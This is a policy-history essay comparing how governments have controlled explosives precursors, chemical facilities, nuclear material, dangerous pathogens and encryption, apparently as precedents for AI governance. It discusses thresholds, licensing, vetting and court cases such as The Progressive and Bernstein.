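In November 2015 and March 2016, terrorists attacked Paris and Brussels with home-made explosives. According to *What you need to know about the EU explosives precursors regulation*, a guide by the chemical supplier Solenis, the EU replaced its existing law with a stricter one because investigations found that the ingredients were too easy to obtain. The new law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), has applied since February 2021. It bars others from supplying restricted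 precursors to the public and bars the public from possessing or using them, so it combines transfer, possession and operation control.

The regulation uses concentration as a capability threshold. It sets a limit for each restricted chemical and, for some, a second, higher limit. National governments may issue licences for concentrations between the two.

| Buyer | Up to the limit | Between the limit and the upper limit | Above the upper limit |
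|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | May buy, hold and use | Only with a licence, in countries that issue them | Prohibited |
| Professional user | May buy, hold and use | May buy after the seller checks the business need | May buy after the seller checks the business need |

For chemicals with no upper limit set for licensing, the public cannot get a licence for anything above the ordinary limit. Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 justifies the upper limits partly on the ground that legitimate private use above them is negligible, because weaker products or alternatives can achieve the same effect. Licence applicants must have a legitimate need, and the authorities must also consider alternatives, storage arrangements and the applicant's background, including any criminal record.

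Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 classes buyers by what they intend to do with a chemical. A science teacher who orders one for school is a professional user, but she is a member of the public if she orders it for a hobby. Anyone selling a restricted precursor to a professional must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use. The regulation includes a standard form on which the customer declares what the chemical is for, and the seller must keep the information for 18 months. This works best when the buyer is an established company with an obvious use for the product. A sole trader working from home is harder to classify, and the National Academies noted that European experience had shown it could be hard to tell commercial customers from private ones.

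A second list covers chemicals that the public can buy without a licence. For both lists, according to a summary by the European Parliament, traders and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction, or an attempted one, within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. They may also refuse the sale. Every country must have a contact point that takes reports day and night. The know-your-customer proposals for cloud companies include a similar reporting duty.

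The test is reasonable grounds for suspicion, as in the British Act of 1883, but shop assistants and marketplace staff must now apply it, often with little information. The National Academies observed in a 2018 study that some suspicious behaviour may show only when buyer and seller meet face to face, which online sales prevent. A person can also buy each ingredient from a different seller, so no seller sees the whole list.

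### Whether restricting ingredients works

When the European Commission (2018) proposed the replacement law, it reported that the amount of precursors on the consumer market had fallen since the first regulation took effect. The National Academies found preliminary evidence of the same decline, and also found that the controls had made it easier for authorities to investigate suspicious incidents. The controls had left some businesses and users worse off, but its committee did not think the evidence was good enough to say whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

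A decline in sales does not show that there were fewer bombs. Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 claims that its predecessor "contributed to reducing the threat", but this is the EU's assessment of its own law. The Paris and Brussels attacks, which took place after the first regulation had begun to apply, show that it could fail, but not how many attacks there would have been without it. Commission guidelines circulated by Fecc (2024), the European association of chemical distributors, describe the threat from home-made explosives as still high and evolving.

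Bombers can also switch ingredients. When the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted individual chemicals, the Provisional IRA changed its methods and caused as much damage as before. The National Academies therefore advised against controlling one chemical at a time, the approach of a proposed American programme for a common fertiliser. Even if a law covered every important precursor, an attacker could still use commercial explosives, a gun, a knife or a vehicle.

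American rules had concentrated on factories, imports and bulk shipments. According to *Greater oversight of precursor chemicals at retail level needed* (2017), a news report on the study, retail sales had not been a major federal focus, despite the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. The committee compared four ways to control sales to private buyers: a ban, a licence, a register of purchases, and existing rules with additional training and reporting. It could not identify one that was better overall. A stricter rule might keep chemicals from more attackers, but it would also prevent more legitimate sales and give attackers more reason to switch to something else.

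The committee asked the Department of Homeland Security to do a fuller analysis, using Europe's experience, before choosing. It also urged governments to do this work before the next attack, because officials under pressure tend to favour any action over none. Britain passed its 1883 Act under that kind of pressure. The Act has lasted for more than 140 years, but that is little evidence of how many bombings it prevented.

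### The American programme that lapsed in 2023

The United States also ran a security programme for chemical plants and warehouses, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, from 2007 to July 2023. The best account of the consequences of its end is *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The programme regulated holders according to how much of a dangerous chemical they had and at what concentration. Officials classed some 3,200 of about 45,000 facilities as high-risk. Each of these had to write a security plan that met 18 standards for such things as fences, access and cyber security, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. The facilities also had to screen staff and unescorted visitors with access to sensitive areas against the government's terrorist watchlist. By 2023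 the government was continuously checking about 500,000 people, at a cost of roughly a dollar per person a year.

The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years, but a senator blocked a motion to consider the bill on 26 July 2023. The programme's legal authority expired two days later, although Congress had not found the programme ineffective. MCAC's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* (2023), a bulletin from a Maryland security centre, reports that the chemical distributors' association had been pressing Congress to renew it. Companies had a practical reason to support the programme, because they can build their own fences but need the government to search the watchlist.

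The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, lost its power to inspect facilities or enforce their security plans. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* adds that facilities no longer had to report which dangerous chemicals they held. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, warned in Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) that the danger to communities was growing every day.

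Three years later, nobody had measured whether she was right. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed how the lapse affected security, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form auditors could readily review. Officials said that past inspections had found unmonitored alarm systems and missing background checks, and that vetting had identified people on the watchlist. This shows that the programme found security gaps, but is weaker evidence that it prevented attacks.

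CISA still offers advice and voluntary assessments, but its active chemical security staff fell from 214 in the 2024 financial year to 52 in 2025, and some companies told the auditors that they now had less contact with the agency. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have their staff vetted voluntarily, and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them. CISA did not accept the recommendation. Its officials had raised privacy concerns and said that they could not predict how many facilities would take part. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported that the mandatory programme was still lapsed in November 2026, largely because of one senator's objection.

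## Nuclear material and dangerous pathogens

American law most strictly controls the possession of things that could kill thousands of people. It is a crime to keep plutonium or plague bacteria without federal permission, and officials vet both institutions and their individual workers. Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear material in 1946 and later let private companies hold it. By contrast, it left the possession of pathogens largely unregulated until the mid-1990s, then tightened the law three times in six years.

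### The monopoly of 1946

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government did. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount that from 1940 Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues withheld papers so that Nazi Germany could not use them. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the wrong result when they measured graphite themselves, so they turned to heavy water but never obtained enough.

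The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy compulsory and gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all *fissile material*, chiefly the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Holding this material without the commission's permission was an offence. The commission could distribute small amounts to universities and hospitals for research and treatment. Companies could still own uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it after mining.

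Such a complete monopoly was politically possible because there were hardly any private owners to oppose it. The government had built the enrichment plants and reactors itself during the war, and no company yet had a commercial use for what they produced. Guns and farm chemicals, by contrast, already had many private users when governments began to restrict them.

Fissile material is also easier to control than knowledge. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few newly qualified physicists, who had no access to secret information, to design a nuclear bomb from published literature. By 1967 they had a credible design, but they could not have built the bomb without fissile material, which takes large industrial plants to produce.

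### Private possession under licence

By 1954 the monopoly had lost much of its purpose. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so American secrecy no longer kept the weapon from other countries. Nuclear power had also begun to look practical. The government wanted private companies to help pay for it, and feared that Soviet or British reactors would win foreign customers. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

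The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build reactors and hold fissile material under licence. The government still owned the fuel that power companies used until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. Holding fissile material without permission remained a crime even after these changes.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing in 1975, requires more security for material whose type and amount make it more useful for a bomb. It uses three categories for plutonium and three for highly enriched uranium, at least 20 per cent of which is the fissile isotope uranium-235.

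| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Main security duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | Armed guards trained to defeat an armed attack, vaults, federal clearance for staff, exercises with mock attackers |
| II | More than 500 g | More than 1 kg | Secure storage with alarms, screening of staff, random searches |
| III | More than 15 g | More than 15 g | A controlled area, monitoring for intruders, arrangements for calling the police |

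Smaller amounts generally still need a licence. The low-enriched uranium that fuels most power stations stays in Category III no matter how much a factory holds, because nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further. Power stations must still have armed guards because saboteurs could cause a release of radiation.

These are capability thresholds, and they have a firmer basis than a threshold set by the number of operations used to train an AI model. The amount of plutonium needed for an explosion depends on physics and changes little over time. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, so the strictest duties begin well below that amount.

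Ordinary people may keep some less dangerous radioactive materials without a licence. Anyone may collect unprocessed uranium ore as long as they do not refine it. Many household smoke detectors contain a little radioactive americium, and the manufacturer needs a licence for it but the householder does not.

Even material that inspectors can weigh may go unaccounted for. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission found that a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. Investigators spent years considering whether someone had diverted it to Israel, but never established what had happened. Some of it had probably stuck to equipment or gone out with the waste. The commission, which had relied largely on making firms pay for material they lost, later tightened its accounting and security rules.

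### Information that is secret from its creation

The 1946 Act also created a category called *Restricted Data*, which the 1954 Act kept. It covers information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate power, unless the government has released the information. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, even if the person who thought of it has never worked for the government. Other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it.

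The government tried to enforce this rule against the press in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He relied on published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and had no access to classified documents. The editors sent part of the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data, and when the magazine refused to remove the passages, the government went to court.

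Judge Robert Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He reasoned that wrongly stopping publication would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. On 26 March 1979 he barred the magazine from publishing the disputed passages while the case continued.

Other people soon found much the same information. One researcher found a sensitive weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where officials had put it after mistakenly declassifying it. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained information similar to that in Morland's article. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

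The appeals court had heard arguments but had not ruled, so the case created no binding precedent. It showed that a trial judge could accept a prior restraint when Congress had defined the secret information by statute and the feared harm was extreme. It did not settle whether the government can constitutionally suppress information that a private person worked out from public sources. According to Mark and Scher, such a restraint is lawful only if publication would cause a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They expect this test to be the main obstacle to proposals to classify AI research.

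Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a useful precedent and note that there are no widely publicised reports of anyone other than a state possessing a nuclear weapon. They concede that secrecy may have contributed to this only indirectly. The Livermore experiment suggests that the shortage of fissile material mattered more than secrecy.

### A mail order for plague

The United States long regulated pathogens much as it regulated ordinary tools. From 1990, it was a federal crime to possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, but prosecutors had to prove that purpose.

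In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris of Lancaster, Ohio, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria from American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland company that supplies microbes to laboratories. He used his employer's state laboratory permit to have them sent to his house, according to the Las Vegas Sun. A few days later he called to ask about the delivery. HeraldNet reports that the employee who took the call became suspicious and alerted the authorities, who arrived the day after the bacteria were delivered. They found three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria in the glove compartment of his car.

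The Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria* reports that Ohio first charged Harris with receiving stolen property, which carried a maximum sentence of 18 months in jail. Federal prosecutors then charged him with mail and wire fraud for lying to the supplier. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*. The fraud charges depended on his false order. If a supplier had knowingly sold him the bacteria, prosecutors would have had to show that he meant to use them as a weapon.

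It is unclear whether he meant to. Harris said he wanted the bacteria for a book on defending against biological warfare and for work on an antidote, and a Harvard bioterrorism expert who knew him thought he was harmless. But a civil-rights group quoted by the Las Vegas Sun said police had also found homemade explosive devices at his house.

In February 1998 the FBI arrested him again in Nevada, believing he was carrying anthrax. The material was a harmless vaccine, so the Justice Department (1998) moved to dismiss the new charges and pursued him only for violating his probation. The Los Angeles Times' *Community Infected by Germ-Warfare Fears* (1998) describes how his home town had struggled with what to do about a man whose behaviour looked suspicious but was not necessarily illegal.

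### From controlling transfers to controlling possession

Congress responded to the plague order with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, according to *Bioterrorism*, a history by the Federal Select Agent Program, which now enforces the rules. The law required health officials to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* notes that section 511 said possession should be regulated too, but gave officials power only over transfers. Laboratories that shipped or received a listed agent had to register, but those that kept a culture they already had did not have to report it.

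In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to politicians and news organisations. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Because the 1996 rules covered only transfers, investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax.

That October, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, its main response to the attacks of 11 September. The Act barred largely the same groups as the gun law of 1968 from possessing listed agents, along with citizens of countries that the government considers sponsors of terrorism. It also made it an offence to hold any biological agent if no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies the type or amount, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. This is similar to Britain's explosives offence of 1883, except that American prosecutors must prove the lack of a peaceful purpose.

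The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 went further, requiring every laboratory holding a listed agent to register and everyone with access to pass a federal check. Knowingly holding a listed agent without registration became a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, whatever the holder's purpose. In a case like Harris's, prosecutors would now need to prove little more than that he knew what was in the vials and had not registered.

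### How the select agent programme works

The US health and agriculture departments jointly regulate a list of microbes and poisons called *select agents and toxins*. The rules appear in *Select Agents and Toxins*, part of the government's online Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). A registration certificate covers one location and specific agents and activities, and lasts at most three years. Each laboratory must appoint a responsible official who works on site and ensures that every storage and work area is inspected each year. Before people may have access to the agents, the FBI checks whether they fall into a barred category.

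The rules for toxins depend on quantity. A researcher may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, but the supplier must record who is receiving it and why, and report anything suspicious. There is no such allowance for living microbes because, unlike plutonium, a tiny sample can be grown into a large amount in a laboratory, much as a computer file can be copied.

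Hospitals may find a listed microbe in a patient's sample without looking for it, so they don't have to register if they secure the sample, report it, and either destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory within about a week.

In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with approved access. It carried out 196 inspections and suspended or revoked no registrations. These figures come from its 2024 annual report, the newest listed in mid-2026 on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's page *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. The FBI identified 18 applicants as barred, most often because they were in the country unlawfully or had a serious conviction, and four appealed without success.

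Laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases that year. The programme counts any event that may have exposed a worker, such as a spill or a needle injury, as a release, and none of the 273 made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories, such as those in hospitals, reported 190 of the releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment. Some of their staff had handled samples on an open bench before learning what the samples contained. The laboratory recovered one of the nine losses, and the programme attributed the other eight to record-keeping problems.

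According to the programme, work in registered laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no reported illness among the public since 2003. That is a good safety record, but the programme depends heavily on laboratories to report their own failures. The record is also weak evidence that nobody has stolen a pathogen, because a thief could take a drop from a vial, grow more elsewhere and leave the number of vials unchanged.

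The programme has missed serious failures. In 2015 officials discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had for years been sending out anthrax samples that were supposed to be dead but contained live spores. The samples had reached laboratories in all 50 states. The government amended the rules in 2017, and laboratories must now kill a sample with a method that tests have shown to work before they can treat it as dead.

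### Changing the list, and looking beyond it

In January 2025 the government removed five agents from the list, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock but can also make people ill. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) also reports that Nipah virus moved up to Tier 1, the group with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse. The three *Brucella* species had been the agents most often registered with the CDC, so some laboratories may no longer be subject to the programme.

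Researchers can see clearly what a list covers, but regulators cannot anticipate everything dangerous when they write one. The select agent rules apply to genetic material that can produce a listed virus but not to shorter dangerous sequences, a gap that *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* identifies as a key limitation. Scientists in Canada showed why this gap matters when they reported in 2018 that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company for about $100,000. The work took expert virologists, and part of the argument for controlling AI now concerns how far it could replace such expertise.

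In July 2026 the US government replaced earlier rules on *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily, with a policy that does not depend on a list. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* says the policy focuses on an experiment's possible consequences, which researchers and agencies must assess before the government awards any money. Because the policy works through funding, a scientist who ignores it risks losing a grant, whereas one who holds an unregistered select agent risks prison. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support.

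Canada, which has required licences for a wider range of human pathogens since 2015, also strengthened its law in March 2026. The Agence de la santé publique du Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada renforce la surveillance et la sécurité* (2026) says the amendments improve security screening, make laboratories report less serious incidents as well, and add provisions on remote access to containment facilities.

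### What the rules cost researchers

Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that officials expected the 2002 rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. Far fewer are registered today. The forecast may have been too high, but some laboratories also destroyed their collections to avoid the burden.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) made the best-known attempt to measure the laws' effect on science, in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They counted published papers about two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, and those papers' authors, before and after the laws. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the select agent list.

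The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose because the government spent much more on biodefence after 2001. But the number per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola, according to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. *Klebsiella* showed no such change. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The Scientist that the cost of research had risen perhaps fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. Scientists also left select agent research at a higher rate than before, but not *Klebsiella* research. Despite fears, research did not become concentrated in a few institutions.

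These figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. *Klebsiella* research had neither the new restrictions nor the sudden increase in funding, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. When a government multiplies spending in a few years, some of the money goes into buildings, equipment and less productive projects, so papers per dollar would fall even without new rules. Papers are also an imperfect measure of research intended to produce vaccines and drugs. The rules plausibly made research slower and more expensive, but this study can't show by how much.

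*Pathogen Security* summarises a more basic objection from Casadevall and Relman. If the rules hold back work on vaccines and treatments, they could leave the public more vulnerable to the diseases the rules are meant to guard against.

Scientists also feared prosecution. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials missing, setting off a bioterrorism alarm. He later said he had accidentally destroyed them, but testified at his trial that he did not clearly remember doing so. The Los Angeles Times' *Doctor Is Sentenced Over Bioterror Scare* reports that a jury convicted him of mislabelling a package of plague samples and exporting it to Tanzania without permission. Most of his 47 convictions concerned money, not plague. The judge gave him a lighter sentence than the guidelines recommended, and remarked that few cases before the court had such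 potential to affect science and medicine.

### The authorised insider

Licensing and vetting keep dangerous material from outsiders, but the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from an insider. It named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had long worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department then declared that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

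The FBI traced rare genetic variants in the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. Investigators also pointed to his late nights in the laboratory shortly before the letters went out and to his attempts to mislead them. They said they had ruled out everyone else with access to the flask.

No court ever tested this case, and there are serious doubts about parts of it. A National Academies committee concluded in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source, but that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The GAO found in 2014 that the FBI had not fully validated its genetic tests or measured their uncertainty. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder unnoticed. The FBI had also wrongly pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, earlier in the investigation. The government later cleared him and paid him a settlement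 worth $5.8 million.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, the vetting that Congress introduced in 2002 would probably not have stopped him. It searches records for such things as convictions and immigration status, and he had no criminal record. Thomas Hamilton, the Dunblane killer, had likewise held his guns with police approval. In 2012 the US government therefore began requiring institutions that hold Tier 1 agents to assess each person's suitability before granting access and to watch for warning signs afterwards. In 2024, 119 institutions were registered to hold these agents. Experts who reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records with a court's permission reported in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance.

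## Cryptography

Encryption turns a readable message into text that only someone with the right key can read. Until the 1970s, mainly soldiers, diplomats and spies used it. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), cryptography in the United States was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Then university researchers began publishing new methods, and banks and later internet companies needed them. American officials tried for years to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, and in 2000 they largely gave up. People often cite the episode as proof that governments cannot control software.

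### Encryption as a munition

US law controlled the transfer of encryption but did not require permission to possess or use it within the country. The State Department's Munitions List, which also covered tanks and military radar, included any system or software able to keep information secret. Exporters of strong encryption generally needed a separate licence for each transaction.

Security agencies feared losing information they were already getting. In evidence quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a State Department official said that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets, including armies, navies, terrorists and drug smugglers, hide their communications. The FBI had a similar worry about domestic wiretaps.

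Unlike a bomb or a pathogen, encryption injures nobody directly, and the same program that hides a smuggler's messages protects a shopper's credit card number. Outsiders also found it hard to judge how much intelligence the country would lose, because most of the evidence was secret.

The rules affected Americans too. Officials treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export, as they later did with gun files. A company that did not want to maintain two versions of a product had a reason to sell the weaker one everywhere.

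### The investigation of PGP

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. He had hurried to finish it because a bill in the Senate urged communications companies to make sure the government could read their customers' messages. Other people posted it online, and copies soon spread abroad. Programmers in Europe and New Zealand helped write the next version, which was released from outside the United States in 1992.

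In February 1993 US customs began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. He said he had not posted the program himself, which would have made the case harder to prove. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

By then his supporters had found a way around the export controls, which did not cover printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version's code and turned them back into working software.

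### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed letting people have strong encryption if the government could get the key. The NSA had designed a chip, Clipper, that would go into telephones and scramble calls using a secret method with 80-bit keys. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government would split a copy of that key into two parts and give them to two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip would transmit the temporary key for that call, locked with its permanent key. Police with legal authority to listen could reassemble the permanent key from the two parts and use it to unlock the temporary one.

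Clipper was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government wanted it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy telephones that American agencies could listen to, and criminals could buy something else. Independent cryptographers could not properly examine its encryption algorithm, which was secret. Civil-liberties groups objected to the store of keys, which would also have been an attractive target for thieves.

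In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the access system. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to verify the data that police would need, so there were only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random data until the chip accepted it, which took less than an hour on the device Blaze tested. The user would then have the NSA's strong encryption without giving police a usable key. Engineers could probably have fixed this, but they could not make people buy the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

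### The bargain of 1996

The National Research Council's *NRC Cryptography Report* (May 1996) recommended that the government relax export controls without ending them. Under its proposal, companies could easily export products with 56-bit keys, and could export stronger products to approved foreign companies that agreed to provide decrypted information in response to lawful requests.

That November, President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. A White House memorandum (1996) explained that civilians increasingly used encryption for legitimate purposes and that the encryption market mattered to the American economy. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List.

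After Clipper failed to sell widely, the government used export rules to promote encryption that officials could unlock. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), mass-market software with 40-bit keys could leave the special controls after a review that might take only seven days. Companies could export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if they submitted a plan to develop or sell "recoverable" encryption, which let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Companies had to show progress every six months to renew this permission. They could export recoverable products to all but seven countries after a single review. The government considered most other exports case by case.

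The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, saw this policy as a new version of Clipper. CDT's *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) argued that the policy would create a worldwide surveillance mechanism without privacy safeguards, and that international communications would stay vulnerable because the leading manufacturers still had to obey the export limits.

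Officials also prepared for two objections. The first was that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, declared that exports could harm national security even so, and that the government could not disclose the relevant facts without revealing secrets. The second was that software is speech. His order stated that the government controlled encryption software because of what it could do, regardless of any information it might convey.

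### Forty bits, fifty-six bits

The export rules used key length as a capability threshold. A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. The crudest way to break a code is a brute-force search, in which a computer tries one key after another. On average, it finds the right one after trying half of the possible keys.

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many. In 1995 a researcher in France used about 120 ordinary workstations to break a message protected by the 40-bit export version of Netscape's browser in eight days. At the same speed, breaking a 56-bit key could have taken him more than a thousand years.

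The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and banks used widely, also had a 56-bit key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, won a public contest to break a DES message with a machine it had built in less than a year for under $250,000. EFF reported that the machine tried more than 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. The previous record, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*, was 39 days and required tens of thousands of computers.

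The machine was somewhat lucky to find the key in 56 hours, because at that speed it would have tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. The table shows how long it would need to try them all.

| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 88 billion keys a second | US export treatment of ordinary commercial products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12.5 seconds | Mass-market software eligible for release after a short review from December 1996 |
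| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days | Allowed from December 1996 in return for a key-recovery plan |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years | Mass-market products released after review from January 2000 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^20 years | Allowed for non-government customers after review from January 2000 |

Most of the budget went on one-off research and design, according to Rambus, so a second machine would have cost much less. John Gilmore, who led the project, said that if a civil-liberties group could build one, "practically anyone else can too", his publisher O'Reilly reported. Six months later the machine and volunteers' computers around the world together found another 56-bit key in nearly 23 hours, according to EFF (1999).

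A limit of this kind suits an intelligence agency if only the agency can break encryption under the limit. Cheaper hardware removed that advantage, so foreign banks that bought American products under the limit became vulnerable to well-funded criminals as well as the agency. Two months after the machine's success, the White House announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery.

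Encryption is also much easier to strengthen than to break. Lengthening a key from 56 bits to 128 takes a programmer very little effort, but it multiplies the work of a brute-force search by 2^72, or nearly five thousand billion billion. Key length therefore gives regulators a far less stable threshold than the amount of plutonium in a bomb.

### Whether source code is speech

Three men who wanted to distribute encryption code challenged the export rules in court. Philip Karn asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included source code for several encryption methods. The department told him the book was not subject to its controls. He then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition.

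In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. He assumed that the First Amendment covered the code, but found that the government was controlling the diskette because it would help foreigners encrypt their messages, not because of the ideas it expressed. Karn argued that the code was already available abroad, but Richey refused to second-guess the president on foreign policy and added that without the controls, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. He also thought it rational to treat the diskette differently from the book, since Karn conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed.

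Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The government controlled encryption but not *one-way hash functions*, which scramble data in a way that is very hard to reverse, and Snuffle turned such a function into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program and even his academic paper about it, but later exempted the paper.

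A trial judge ruled for him, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can operate a computer. Fletcher replied that source code cannot do so until another program translates it into machine instructions, and that expression does not lose constitutional protection just because it has a useful function.

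Fletcher then found that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The only test for refusing a licence was whether officials thought the export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and the applicant could not ask a court to review the decision. The government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would immediately endanger the country, though it had claimed this about the hydrogen-bomb article in 1979.

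The ruling was narrow. Fletcher said much software is surely not expressive, and she gave no opinion on *object code*, the machine instructions that a computer runs. A licensing system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and judicial review might have survived. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought most people want encryption code for what it does, and that turning it into a working program takes only a few keystrokes. He thought Bernstein might have had a good claim about his own academic use, but should not have been able to get the whole system struck down.

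The panel's opinion stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) before a larger panel. The order withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent. The government changed its rules before the larger panel could decide the case. The trial court dismissed the remaining dispute in 2003, after the government indicated that it would not enforce the disputed rules against Bernstein.

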